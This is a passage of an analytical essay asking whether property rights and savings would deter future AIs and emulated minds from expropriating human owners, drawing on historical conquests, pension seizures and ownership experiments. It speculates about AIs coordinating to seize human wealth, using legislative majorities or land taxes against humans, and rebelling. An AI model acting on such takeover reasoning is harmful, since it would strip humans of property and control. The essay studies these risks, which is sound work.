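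They are surely right about the mice. But a baby can't manage an inherited fortune any better than a mouse could, and she often keeps it until she grows up. Trustees look after the money, and a court will punish them if they steal it. Judges were once children and may have children of their own, which may give them a reason to protect a baby's property that they wouldn't have for a mouse's. Among AI judges, only ems would remember being human.

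#### Ants, pigs and the ice cream seller

Humans don't respect the property of animals, and Assadi thinks this is mostly because animals can't understand an offer. He borrows Katja Grace's example of ants, which could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if people could explain the job and what they would get in return. He even thinks it would be a good bargain to give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for not biting. AIs can already talk to humans, so this barrier wouldn't exist.

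The current system of property rights might be replaced by another one. Filan suggested that advanced AIs could come to cooperate in ways that humans can't grasp, just as ants can't grasp a contract. Assadi replied that such gaps in understanding are already normal in the human economy. A man who sells ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or internal software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon doesn't take his cart, and he can take part in the economy at the level he understands. Assadi added the condition that both started out in the same system of property rights.

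But Amazon has little to gain from taking an ice cream cart, and it would have to answer to police who protect the seller because he is a citizen like any other. Human owners in an AI economy would own far more that is worth taking, and AIs would run the police. The comparison shows that a gap in sophistication doesn't by itself lead to robbery, but it's less helpful for predicting what happens when the more sophisticated side also decides who counts as an owner.

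Filan also objected that humans kill pigs, which may not understand contracts but have some idea of not wanting to die. Assadi answered that animals don't themselves observe any rule against killing, so there is no mutual arrangement to include them in. He also thought most people have never considered that something more powerful might one day judge them by how they treated the weak, whereas AIs would know that better AIs were coming. Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, and Assadi agreed.

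That exchange is some evidence against him. People who think hard about being overtaken by AI could easily draw the lesson he expects AIs to draw, but most haven't changed what they eat. They may reasonably believe that their diet won't affect how AIs behave, and an individual AI could reason the same way about human property.

#### Slavery and the line between humans and AIs

Assadi agrees that denying AIs any rights would make the division between humans and AIs very obvious. If every AI is a slave and every owner is a human, AIs have no need to debate where to draw the line. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. In the Third Servile War, rebel slaves crucified captured Roman citizens, and in 1804 Haiti's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

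American slavery shows that owners can make a selective rule last, and it suggests how the victims of such a rule come to see everyone on the other side. Humans who wanted AIs to think of them as fellow owners would have to let AIs own things. That would remove one reason for AIs to unite against humans, but AIs would still stand to profit from doing so.

### What conquerors left alone

People who worry about AI sometimes treat the conquest of weaker peoples by technologically advanced ones as a preview of what AI might do to humans, but Assadi thinks they exaggerate how much the conquerors took. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands, and the rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. According to Filan's interview with Assadi, the Spanish turned the Aztec royal family into nobles and let the city of Tlaxcala keep some of its land. Assadi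 also cites a story that the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and use the country as pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the people instead.

In each of these cases the conquered people had something to offer besides their property. Assadi himself says that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run, and that the Mongols spared the Chinese so they could tax their work. Human rentiers would have no work to tax and no subjects to keep in order. Their wealth would be more like Aztec gold, which *on owning galaxies* gives as a contrasting example. The Spanish took the gold because it was just as valuable without its owners.

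#### The Cherokee

According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting and older kinds of farming for modern agriculture. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could have the rest. The Cherokee took up modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and the US government under President Andrew Jackson broke its treaties and forced the Cherokee and other tribes to move to Oklahoma.

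Assadi, who told Filan that he is no expert on this history, thinks Jackson's policy was irrational even from a selfish point of view. Other tribes learned not to trust American promises, so they had more reason to fight instead of negotiating, which made later wars more costly.

But all of those costs came from Native Americans. Assadi doesn't claim that white Americans stopped trusting their own deeds or invested less in their farms, which would have supported the premise that no one's property is safe unless everyone's is. He describes something closer to the opposite, a country that took one group's land and went on protecting the land of its own citizens. If AIs took everything from all humans at once, there wouldn't even be an equivalent of the other tribes, because no humans would have property left to lose.

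The case also weakens the argument from gradual integration. The Cherokee had adopted American farming and forms of government, and they had treaties. They were also working owners, so a rule against idleness wouldn't have applied to them. None of this helped much once the settlers wanted the land and the president sided with them.

#### Tasmania

The colonisation of Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows in which taking everything was rational for the takers. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. Anthropologists disagree about whether the Tasmanians could still make fire. Assadi says that when Europeans arrived around 1800, there was no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. Settlers and small Tasmanian family bands killed one another in scattered fighting, and the Europeans eventually sent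 the few remaining Tasmanians to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi mentions one surviving population, descended from Tasmanian women and seal hunters.

Assadi saw two differences from the future he expects. The gap in capability was enormous from the start, and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan replied that the gap between AIs and humans would presumably become that large eventually. Assadi agreed, but thought that by then humans and AIs would have been part of the same system for a long time.

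So the safety of human property depends entirely on the system humans share with AIs. The Cherokee are a better test of such a system than the Tasmanians, because they had dealt with the United States through treaties for years. The result is discouraging, since they were still forced off their land. British India is more encouraging because some princes kept their lands, though those princes were useful to the British.

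#### Taking part of it

Filan pointed out that even Jefferson's gentler plan involved taking most of the land. Assadi accepted this and described the plan as a "semi-coerced sale", in which the tribes would get ploughs or training in return. He thought it was economically rational, though he wasn't calling it just. He also expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose their property in them.

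His argument is therefore mainly about total expropriation, and humans could lose a lot even if that never happened. Whether such a loss would be a disaster depends on how rich they had become. In the earlier example, human investments grow 64-fold in a year. A human who then lost 90% of her wealth would still have more than six times what she started with. She would be much worse off if the AIs took another 90% the following month.

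### Taxes set by an AI majority

AIs that controlled the legislature could tax human property away without seizing it or formally changing any title. If 8 trillion AIs shared a country with 8 billion humans, and everyone had one vote, humans would cast about 0.1% of the votes. If votes were weighted by speed and AIs ran at 1,000 times human speed, the human share would be about one in a million.

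Voting also makes it easier for AIs to act together. Young people today who wanted to take everything from the old would have to organise against many established interests, even if they had no parents to care about and no plans to retire. AIs that controlled a legislature could vote to take human property, and none of them would have to risk revolting alone.

Whether ems would oppose a tax depends on the kind of tax. A general tax on investment income falls on retired ems as well as humans. If it took half of all interest, an em that could have retired at 10 times human speed would have to retire at 5 times. Ems that expect to live on their savings should oppose such a tax, and their opposition would incidentally protect humans, as Hanson hopes.

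A tax on land is much more dangerous to humans. A human needs a home, and a modest flat might hold several hundred server racks, while a slow em needs only a small fraction of one rack. A tax equal to the full rental value of land would therefore cost humans a lot and retired ems almost nothing. A tax on physical matter would have a similar effect. Such laws can separate biological from digital owners while seeming to apply to everyone.

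One answer is for humans to put their wealth in funds that hold a share of the whole economy. The funds would grow with the economy, and the land tax would be easy to pay unless land became unusually scarce. How well this works depends on how closely the funds keep up with the economy's growth.

Suppose a woman has investments worth 1,000 times the annual rental value of her home, and she must pay that full rental value as a land tax. The rental value doubles every month along with the economy. If her investments double only every two months, the tax exceeds their returns after about 22 months, and her money runs out two months later. If her investments also double every month, her money lasts for about 1,000 years.

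Another answer is that whoever votes for such a tax invites others to do the same to them. Groups often leave alone things they could gain by taking, and modern countries tolerate small communities like the Amish that could hardly defend themselves. This is a good reply when the tax is on idle wealth, because most savers will be idle one day, but it's much weaker when the tax is on something that only humans need in large amounts. The Amish example is also limited, because the Amish work, farm their own land and vote, and nobody would become much richer by dispossessing them.

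A rate of loss that seems slow to AIs could be very fast for humans. Suppose ems vote for a 5% levy on human wealth once in each working career of 100 subjective years. The levy would seem rare and moderate to them. But ems running at 1,000 times human speed would go through ten such careers in a calendar year, so the levies would take about 40% of human wealth in the first year and more than 90% within five, not counting any investment returns.

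Humans could also lose their property through contracts they signed willingly. The post on galaxies suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. A human might protect herself by hiring an AI agent with a legal duty to act in her interest, as trustees have now. That would help her avoid being talked into a bad contract, but it wouldn't stop a legislature from passing a law that takes her property.

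Some taxes on rich humans could benefit humans as a group. The same post points out that an AI that cared about humanity's interests might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it took over. It might take from human billionaires to support people who had owned nothing but their ability to work. That would override the billionaires' property rights but leave most humans better off.

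### Workers who pay for pensioners

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks that humans should want AIs to have a stake in existing laws because humans will depend on those laws for everything. He compares AIs and humans to taxpayers and the old. He estimates that an American with a six-figure income pays roughly 20% of it to old people. Hardly anyone would voluntarily give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, who might well be a millionaire. People pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or leaving a country where their business is doing well.

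Patel's comparison is more demanding than Hanson's, because workers give idle owners money as well as leaving them alone, which is all Hanson asks. Patel recognises a limit, and says that people might leave or stop cooperating if the tax were 99%, or if they weren't allowed to work at all.

Ems on a subsistence wage would reach the limit much sooner. If a worker's pay is 1% above its running cost, a 20% tax leaves it about 19% short of that cost, so nobody can keep running it. Employers would have to raise pay to about 25% above running cost, and would hire fewer ems. Part of the tax would then fall on the owners of firms, many of them human. Patel's pensioners, by contrast, can live off the workers because human workers earn far more than they need to survive.

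Patel also argues that humans start in a strong position because they own the computers, factories and power contracts, and the first advanced AIs will still need humans for physical work. An AI firm could try to build its own civilisation in the desert, but firms that rented what they needed from humans would grow faster. This gives the first AIs a good reason to accept human law, though the reason weakens once AIs own factories.

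A commenter on Patel's essay objected that groups that have lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power, and cited the European aristocracy. Patel had noted that a government founded in the 1780s still governs Apple. The commenter thought this proved little because labour's share of national income has barely changed in more than a century, so governments still need their people as a power base. In the commenter's view, a government whose revenue came from AIs would no longer need them.

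Pensioners have plenty of political influence even though they do no work, but they are weak evidence against the reader's claim, which is about what happens when a whole population stops being needed. Pensioners are a minority within a population that governments do need, and they are the parents of workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves. There is very little history of a whole population no longer being needed. Humans in Hanson's scenario would still own property, so they would lose their economic power gradually, as their share of the economy shrank.

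### Aristocrats who were overtaken

Beren Millidge uses the landed aristocracy to argue that human owners could lose control without anyone robbing them. In most societies before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held almost all the capital and ran politics. Within a century or two, they had become minor players or irrelevant, even though industry needed enormous investments in factories, canals and railways and they had started with the capital. This happened violently in many countries but peacefully in many others.

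Millidge first explains that land had been the most valuable kind of capital, but factories and supply chains came to earn far more. The aristocrats could in theory have sold their estates and bought a share of every new industry, but most of the growth came from new firms, and it is very hard to invest in all of those. Successful founders often started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they didn't need much of the aristocrats' money. Landowners also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a particular site, so they had to charge something like a market rent, and the industrialists kept the difference.

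The same things could happen to humans who own today's companies. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of economic growth, they will have half of it left after 69 rounds. If they lose half in each round, they will have less than a thousandth left after ten. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. He also expects owners to have little control over firms that AIs manage, since the managers would know far more about the business and think much faster.

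This weakens the hope that an index fund will keep up with an AI economy. It's less of a problem for Hanson's view, since he already expects the human share of wealth to shrink while human fortunes grow. Millidge agrees that people who start with significant capital and invest it well could become far richer, and that nearly everyone might live in great abundance.

Millidge disagrees with Patel's reader about politics. He thinks human political power on Earth will probably outlast human economic power, and that growing welfare states will pass much of the new wealth to people who no longer work. He bases this on existing trends, but those trends come from countries that still depend on human workers and soldiers.

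The peaceful cases give Hanson some support. Industrialists who could have used their new power to confiscate the old estates often grew richer than the landowners instead. But aristocrats could go into business themselves, and their children could marry the children of factory owners, so after a few generations it was hard to tell which class a family belonged to. Humans could blur the line between human and digital owners in a somewhat similar way, by paying for ems of themselves and leaving them their property. Some humans would then have family among the digital owners.

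## What happens when human workers are given property

Ems would start out as copies of human minds, so what people do after acquiring property is some guide to what ems would do. Economists have studied this with land titles, shares and houses. New owners might come to think better of markets, work harder to protect their own assets, or become less willing to take what belongs to others. Only the last change would do much for human rentiers, because ems could like markets and guard their own savings while still voting to take everything humans own.

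People's opinions affect what they buy, so comparing owners with non-owners can't by itself show whether property changes opinions. *Stock market aversion?* (Kaustia and Torstila, 2011) found that a moderate left-wing voter in Finland was 17–20% less likely to own shares than a moderate right-wing one, after allowing for income, wealth and education. The useful studies are those in which a lottery, an experiment or an accident decided who got the property.

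### What owners think of markets

In 1981, about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They thought it belonged to the state, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to expropriate the land, compensate the owners, and give the squatters title. Eight owners accepted the money and five went to court. One of the five eventually settled, but the other four cases were still open twenty years later. Whether a family got title therefore depended on the decision of a landowner it couldn't have identified when it chose its plot.

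*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) used interviews from 2003 to compare 313 of these households, all of which had arrived before the landowners made their decisions. A polling firm asked 546 people across greater Buenos Aires the same questions.

| Belief | Squatters without title | Squatters with title | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can succeed without a large supportive group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
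| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| Other people can be trusted | 29% | 41% | 48% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 78% | 73% |

Only the difference on hard work was too small to distinguish from chance. The published version of the study, *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), combines the answers into an index of pro-market beliefs, which was 20% higher for squatters with title. Better schooling or higher incomes don't seem to explain this difference, because it hardly changed when Di Tella and colleagues allowed for them.

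These are beliefs about how the world works, and they could strengthen or weaken respect for property. Someone who comes to think that money matters for happiness might be more tempted by other people's money.

Even small shareholdings can change opinions too. *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, by Margalit and Shayo, reports an experiment with a national sample in England. According to their VoxEU summary, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the sample included 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. Margalit and Shayo assigned 1,560 of them to receive £50 that they could invest repeatedly over six weeks. Some participants traded real company shares with real money, while others used pretend money or bought assets tied to the results of American sports teams.

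Margalit and Shayo found that trading real shares with real money moved people's views on fairness, redistribution and luck to the right by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Most of the overall effect remained a year later. They detected no effect from trading with pretend money, and the effect of trading sports assets was smaller and not statistically significant. Among share traders, support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market also rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24%, but views on unemployment benefits didn't change.

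Votes seem to move in the same direction. In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013) studied customer-owned companies that converted into listed firms. These were local telephone companies, and their conversion made many people shareholders without their choosing to invest (Kaustia, 2009). In the paper's journal version, the right-of-centre share of the vote in the affected areas rose by 1.7–2.7 percentage points. Comparisons with companies that converted without listing their shares suggest that the cause was owning listed shares, not simply greater wealth or different taxes.

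A voter who turns against redistribution is protecting richer people's property as well as their own, so these two studies are slightly encouraging for human rentiers. But people vote for right-wing parties for many reasons, and the vote shares are for whole areas, so they don't show how individual shareholders voted. Land titles in Solano had no measurable effect on whether people wanted the government to tax the rich to give to the poor.

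### What owners do for their own assets

Homeowners give the clearest evidence that people act to protect what they own. In *Does Homeownership Influence Political Behavior?*, Hall and Yoder (2019) linked property deeds to voting records for more than 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina, and found that people became substantially more likely to vote in local elections after buying a home. The increase was almost twice as large when the ballot included a zoning question, and it was larger for people who had bought more expensive homes.

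Voting records don't show which way anybody voted. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2022), in an article about the study, supposes that voters hoping to raise the value of their homes will favour zoning that keeps out poorer people and prevents new building. If so, they are defending their own property by limiting what other landowners can do with theirs. Ems with savings might do the same. An em that owned shares in a data centre could vote for rules that protected the data centre and forced humans off the land next door.

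Ownership can also make people more careful about conflict. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) randomly assigned Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to likely voters before the 2015 Israeli election and gave them incentives to trade for up to seven weeks. They sent the voters no political messages. The traders shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process and became less opposed to concessions for peace.

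Jha and Shayo think that trading made people more aware of what conflict costs the whole economy. They reject the more obvious explanation, that the traders voted for whatever would raise the value of their assets. In the inequality g > q·w + d, greater awareness of that cost would mean a higher estimate of *d*, the loss from disruption. Ems that followed the markets might likewise expect a seizure of human property to be expensive. This would protect humans only from seizures that looked disruptive, and a well-planned transfer of shares might not look disruptive.

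### Whether owners respect other people's property

The Solano interviews included a question very close to the one ems would face: is it right for a family to occupy land that another family owns but isn't using? Squatters with title were no more likely than those without it to say this was wrong. The estimated difference was about three percentage points, and its direction changed when Di Tella and colleagues added controls. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference of around ten points either way, but the study found no evidence that gaining title made people more protective of owners who leave their land unused.

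All of these people had themselves occupied somebody else's idle land, so they couldn't call such occupations wrong without condemning their own. In this they resemble ems that have already shared in a seizure. The province took land from one group, gave it to another and then protected the titles of the new owners, who could value those titles without regretting how they got them.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Benin, where a public lottery decided which villages joined a land reform. In about 300 of the 576 eligible villages, surveyors recorded who held each plot, giving villagers rights that state courts would enforce. The other villages kept their customary system, in which local authorities settle land disputes.

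Fabbri and Dari-Mattiacci visited 16 of these villages in 2017 (*The Virtuous Cycle of Property*, 2021). They gave some participants ten coins each, worth about $1.70 in total, and let 127 others decide how many of a fellow villager's coins to take. Taking was anonymous and could not be punished. In villages with the reform, 26% of the deciders took nothing, compared with 5% in villages without it. They estimate that the reform reduced taking by 40–60%.

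A larger experiment in 2020, reported in *Strangers' property* (Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli, 2024), found a much smaller effect. It included 575 people in 32 villages, and this time participants could also take from an anonymous person in a different village.

| Average number taken, out of 10 tokens | Villages without the reform | Villages with the reform | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a fellow villager | 3.76 | 3.34 | 11% |
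| From a stranger | 4.96 | 4.36 | 12% |

The later figures are probably the better guide, since they come from twice as many villages and follow a plan that Fabbri and colleagues registered in advance. They show that formal ownership can make people respect a stranger's property somewhat more, even when nobody is watching. This is the only one of these studies that measures the behaviour human rentiers would rely on.

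But the reform didn't make people treat strangers more like neighbours. The gap between how much people took from strangers and how much they took from fellow villagers was about the same in both groups of villages. People in the reformed villages still took more from strangers than people in the other villages took from their neighbours. If ems regarded humans as outsiders, owning property might make them treat humans slightly better, but still worse than they treated other ems.

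Participants generally took more from owners who hadn't earned their wealth. In half of the sessions, owners earned their tokens by sliding 200 toothpicks through a small hole in a box, while in the other half they were simply given them. This is bad news for humans who live on investments while ems do the work. However, the reform reduced taking by the same amount in both cases, so the restraint it added didn't depend on thinking that the owner deserved the money.

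The reduction was clear among participants with above-median incomes and among those living near a paved road. Among poorer and more remote participants, it was not statistically significant. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that titles changed behaviour only among people who could use the courts. Participants expected a court case to cost 716,000 CFA francs on average, several months' income for a typical participant, and those far from a paved road expected to pay about three times as much as those near one. Titles may have had an effect on the poor that the study didn't detect, but the pattern is worrying because most ems would be poor relative to their running costs.

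The experiments also leave out much of what would make human property tempting. Participants stood to gain less than two dollars each and couldn't join with others to divide a fortune. The strangers were other villagers in rural Benin, probably about as poor as the people taking from them. In the 2020 experiment, every participant chose how much to take before knowing whether they would be the taker or the owner, whereas an em deciding what to do about human property would know that it couldn't turn out to be the human owner.

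### When states took retirement savings

By the 2000s, millions of people in Argentina, Hungary and Poland had the kind of savings that Hanson's hope depends on, in individual accounts at privately managed pension funds that held shares and government bonds. If planning to retire makes workers defend property, we would expect them to have defended these accounts. The governments of all three countries still took most or all of the money.

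| Country | Amount | Average per member | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2008 | About $30 billion | About $3,000 | A law closed the private funds and moved every account into the state system |
| Hungary, 2010–11 | Nearly 3 trillion forints (roughly $14 billion) | A little under $5,000 | Members who kept their accounts would stop earning rights to a state pension |
| Poland, 2014 | 153 billion zlotys (about $50 billion) | About $3,000 | A law moved 51.5% of each account to the state, which cancelled the government bonds it received |

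In Argentina, the government announced its plan to take over private pension funds in October 2008, and both houses of Congress had approved it by late November. Fund managers and opposition parties objected, and share prices fell sharply, but most of the 9.5 million members did little to resist. The government had let them switch to the state system a year earlier and most had stayed in the private funds, so they weren't all eager to leave.

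Hungary's government pressured members into giving up their pension accounts themselves. About 97% of the 3 million members moved to the state system by the deadline. The pension funds' trade association protested. Members might have turned to the constitutional court, but parliament had recently limited the court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

In Poland, the funds, employers' groups and several well-known economists campaigned against the transfer, but the constitutional tribunal upheld most of it in 2015. Members who still wanted part of their future contributions paid into a private fund had to file a declaration, and only about 15% did.

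Whether these were expropriations is debatable. The contributions had been compulsory, and the Polish government maintained that they were public money. All three governments offered rights to a state pension in return. Members who believed the offer still expected a retirement income, and with only a few thousand dollars at stake on average, they had little reason to resist. Members who expected the state to break its promise may have felt robbed.

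None of these governments had to attack property in general. People kept their houses, bank deposits and any shares they held outside the pension funds, so most citizens could tolerate the change without fearing for everything they owned. Ems might tolerate a law aimed only at humans in the same way.

An em government could make the same kind of offer. It could take an em's savings and promise to run the em in retirement at the speed those savings would have paid for. The em would then care a great deal about the government's promise and hardly at all about property titles, so humans would lose an ally even though the em was just as keen to retire. A cautious em might refuse, since it would have to trust the government for as long as it wanted to go on running, but the Hungarian government made refusing its offer expensive.

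We can't infer from three seizures how often savers manage to protect their accounts. Many countries have large private pension funds that no government has taken, and some of those governments may have held back because they feared how savers would react.

Public opinion can also turn against private ownership when its benefits are unevenly spread. Argentina renationalised its main water company two years before the pension seizure. *Reality versus Propaganda in the Formation of Beliefs about Privatization* (2009), by the economists who studied the squatters, surveyed poor and middle-income households about the company's years in private hands. Most opinions were negative, especially among households that hadn't benefited and those that interviewers had reminded of the government's criticisms. In an em economy, spurs and indebted copies would be the obvious audience for a campaign against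 human owners.

### From human owners to ems

These findings describe human minds, so they apply much more directly to ems than to AIs with no human original. But ems would not be a representative sample of humanity. Most would be copies of a few very productive people, many of whom would have owned houses and shares for years before being scanned. A study comparing poor families with and without land titles is weak evidence of how another small asset would affect such people. Its result is also an average, which could be a very poor guide to ems if the few people copied most often were atypical.

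#### Copying the experience of ownership

Copying could make any change of attitude very easy to spread. If owning shares for six subjective weeks makes an em more favourable to markets, an operator can give shares to one em and then copy it a million times. Every copy would remember owning shares, including the spurs that own nothing.

We can't learn from human studies whether a copy's memory of its savings would be enough. In Benin, the effect was larger when Fabbri and colleagues excluded people in reformed villages who had no land covered by the reform. This suggests that personal experience matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of having owned something from the effect of still owning it. A copy that remembers its savings but starts without them might feel more like someone whose property the state has just taken than like an owner.

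Employers would also choose which ems to copy, and could pick originals who were unusually respectful of property, as Caplan would probably expect. A group planning a seizure could just as easily pick originals with unusually little respect for property.

#### Em speed

The studies measured the effects of ownership over periods that a fast em would live through in days or hours. Margalit and Shayo checked their participants again after a year, which an em running at 1,000 times human speed would live through in less than nine hours. The Benin experiments took place up to ten years after the reform, and the Solano interviews up to fourteen years after the first titles. The same em would live through fourteen years in about five calendar days. Humans would need ems to go on respecting their property for far longer than that, and nobody has followed the effects of ownership for even one human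 lifetime.

Ems' speed would also make it hard for humans to resist a seizure. Argentina's Congress approved the pension law about a month after the government announced it. If an em legislature approved a similar law one subjective month after it was announced, humans would have around 43 minutes to object, while ems with savings would have the full month. Unless humans had AI agents acting for them, they would depend almost entirely on those ems to oppose the law.

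#### Small margins

The English experiment suggests that even a small stake can change someone's mind. With a saving margin of only 1%, an em halfway through its career would own far more, relative to its living costs, than the £50 that Margalit and Shayo's participants received. But those participants made their own investment decisions with real money. If a clan's managers looked after its members' retirement accounts, the members might be affected little more than the people who traded with pretend money.

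Small owners can also have trouble keeping their titles in order. In *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016) found that many very poor families who had received titles near Buenos Aires later returned to informal ownership when events in their lives required new paperwork.

Legal help would be expensive for ems relative to their savings, even though em lawyers would earn little more than their running costs. If all ems cost about the same to run, a case that takes a lawyer 100 hours costs a worker about 100 hours' pay. A worker that can save 1% of its pay has to work 10,000 hours to save that much. The poorer participants in Benin similarly held titles they could hardly afford to defend. Ems could reduce the cost by bringing cases as a clan, but a worker whose clan didn't do this might go its whole career without being able to enforce its right to its savings.

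## Whether AIs that are trained rather than emulated would save or retire

Hanson's ems save for retirement because they are copies of people, who get tired and expect to grow old. Developers instead train today's AI systems by adjusting a large neural network until it predicts text and performs tasks well. Such a system has no body to wear out, and developers don't have to give it a wish to stop working, though it may have read a great deal about pensions. If it doesn't want to retire, it needs some other reason to own things and to care whether the law protects them.

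### The wish to retire

In Filan's interview, Assadi suggested that AIs might want to work for a while and then retire to enjoy their wealth, but only as an "even more speculative alternative" to his main argument. Filan replied that anyone building an AI to do work would prefer one that didn't want to stop, and Assadi agreed, other things being equal. Filan thought humans retire because they get worse at their jobs, and that people came to see retirement as fun only once it existed.

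Assadi thought an AI that hoped to retire rich might benefit its builder by working harder, like start-up founders who plan to work very hard for ten years and then sail around the world on a yacht. He also wondered whether retirement might be a convergent instrumental subgoal, one that agents with very different aims would all find useful. But he said he had no idea whether AIs would want to retire, and he didn't want to base any argument on the idea that they would.

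A builder who can make an AI want to retire can presumably make it want to work hard instead, which is cheaper because the AI never stops working. Investors offer founders a fortune because they can't choose what founders want. Offering AIs retirement would be useful mainly to a builder with poor control over what its AIs want, for instance because they had picked up human desires from human writing.

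### The paperclip investor

Assadi's main argument requires only that an AI have a lasting goal. His paperclip maximiser, for example, works and invests to buy as many paperclips as it can. The AI doesn't need to enjoy leisure or like owning things. Money is useful to it for buying paperclips, and investing lets it buy more of them later.

Such an AI could save more than any em. Suppose the price of paperclips stays constant, investments grow at rate r, and λ is the yearly chance that nobody honours the AI's title any longer. Money that would buy one paperclip today buys, on average,

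e^((r − λ)T)

paperclips after T years. Waiting is better whenever r is greater than λ, which is also the condition for an em to live on its interest instead of spending its savings at once. But a retired em spends that interest, whereas the paperclip AI has no reason to stop reinvesting. If money doubles every month, its savings grow about 4,000-fold in a year while the retiree's stay the same. (Taken literally, the formula tells the AI never to buy a paperclip. In practice it would start buying when growth slowed or the law began to look shaky.)

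The AI would also want its property protected after it stopped working. Once better AIs had taken its job, it could leave its money in a fund with instructions to buy paperclips, and switch itself off to save the running cost. The fund would depend on laws that protect the property of owners who do no work. People who live off their investments depend on the same laws, so Hanson's comparison could apply even to an AI that doesn't want rest.

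Lasting goals would also give short-lived copies a clearer stake in savings. An em that will end in three hours may or may not think of its original's savings as its own. Copies of the paperclip AI all want paperclips, whichever copy buys them, so a single account could give a million of them something to lose. But their shared goal would also make it easier for them to plan together to seize property.

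The paperclip AI would also be less cautious than a retired em. In the earlier example, a retiree offered loot that would double its savings should refuse if the added risk of losing everything exceeded about 2.7%. An AI that values every paperclip equally should accept the same offer at any risk below 50%. Its savings might be much larger than the em's, but the same amount of savings would do less to deter it from taking risks.

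Assadi also grants that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had. He doubts that anyone could negotiate with an AI with the aims of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer.

### An AI that wants only to finish its task

Assadi's proposal covers only AIs with fairly constant goals, and he told Filan that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 didn't yet qualify.

An AI that has no aims left after translating a document has no use for a wage, so it has no reason to save one or to defend the law that protects savings. But a share of humans' property would be equally useless to it. In the inequality g > q·w + d, both its gain and its possible losses are zero.

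Such an AI wouldn't steal for its own benefit. But if someone told it to transfer every human's shares to a new owner, it would have no savings of its own to protect by refusing. Human owners would have to rely on the restraint of whoever instructed the AI, and on any training its developers had given it to refuse such orders.

Longer tasks blur the distinction. An AI instructed to run a company for ten years has something very like a lasting goal during that time. Like a trustee, it would want the company's property to be secure, but it might be happy to see the company's rivals lose theirs.

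### Wages that go back to the maker

Filan asked why anybody would build AIs that could keep their own wages. He had earlier suggested to Salib that proposing such rights might secretly be a way to pause AI, since training is expensive and the developer might get nothing back.

Assadi's simplest answer was that developers would train AIs to hand over most or all of their wages voluntarily. He thought Anthropic could fairly easily train a version of Claude to do this. Filan suspected that such training would become harder as AIs learned to pursue longer projects. When Assadi asked whether the difficulty would start with ten-hour tasks, Filan said six-month tasks sounded closer but declined to make that a prediction.

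In his essay, Assadi counts this arrangement as a benefit, because developers could recover their costs only by making AIs want what the developers want. Filan objected that fear of a revolt already gives developers a reason to do this. Assadi replied that a revolt would endanger everyone, so each company bears only part of the risk it creates. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in the early 1830s, someone in the Virginia legislature's debate compared slavery to tiger farming, which might be profitable for the farmer but is dangerous for the neighbours.

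An AI that hands over all its wages has no savings to lose, so the two benefits that Assadi hopes for compete for the same money. The AI might still protect its maker's property because it wants its maker to be rich. But this loyalty to one owner might even tempt it to take from other humans on its maker's behalf.

Filan similarly noted that if developers can make AIs give away their wages, they can probably make them respect humans in other ways, so property rights hardly matter. Assadi agreed that his proposal would have little point if developers could be sure of doing this forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift as people and AIs repeatedly choose which systems to copy. The first AIs might be loyal, and property law would protect humans from later ones that weren't.

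The changeover could be dangerous. When the AIs lost their loyalty and stopped wanting to hand over their wages, they would have the right to save but would not yet own anything.

Assadi's compromise is to let the maker keep a fixed share of an AI's earnings, like equity in a company. Filan found this more convincing and suggested 10%. Whether that share is enough depends on the cost of training. As Assadi understands it, developers spend about as much on training a model as on running it over its lifetime. If so, the maker's share determines how much an AI must earn before it is worth building. The table below gives all amounts as multiples of the AI's lifetime running cost, which the AI pays itself.

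| Maker's share of wages | Wages needed to repay training | Left for the AI after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |

With a 10% share, developers would build only AIs that could earn ten times their running cost. There would be few of these AIs, and they would have a lot to lose. With a 50% share, developers could afford to build many more, but the AIs would have nothing left to save. A developer that could sell a vast number of copies would need much less from each, but competition would then push wages down towards running cost, as in Hanson's scenario, and the AIs would again have little to save.

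### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published in the Virginia Law Review, offers AIs a reason for peace that doesn't depend on savings. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, propose letting highly capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can.

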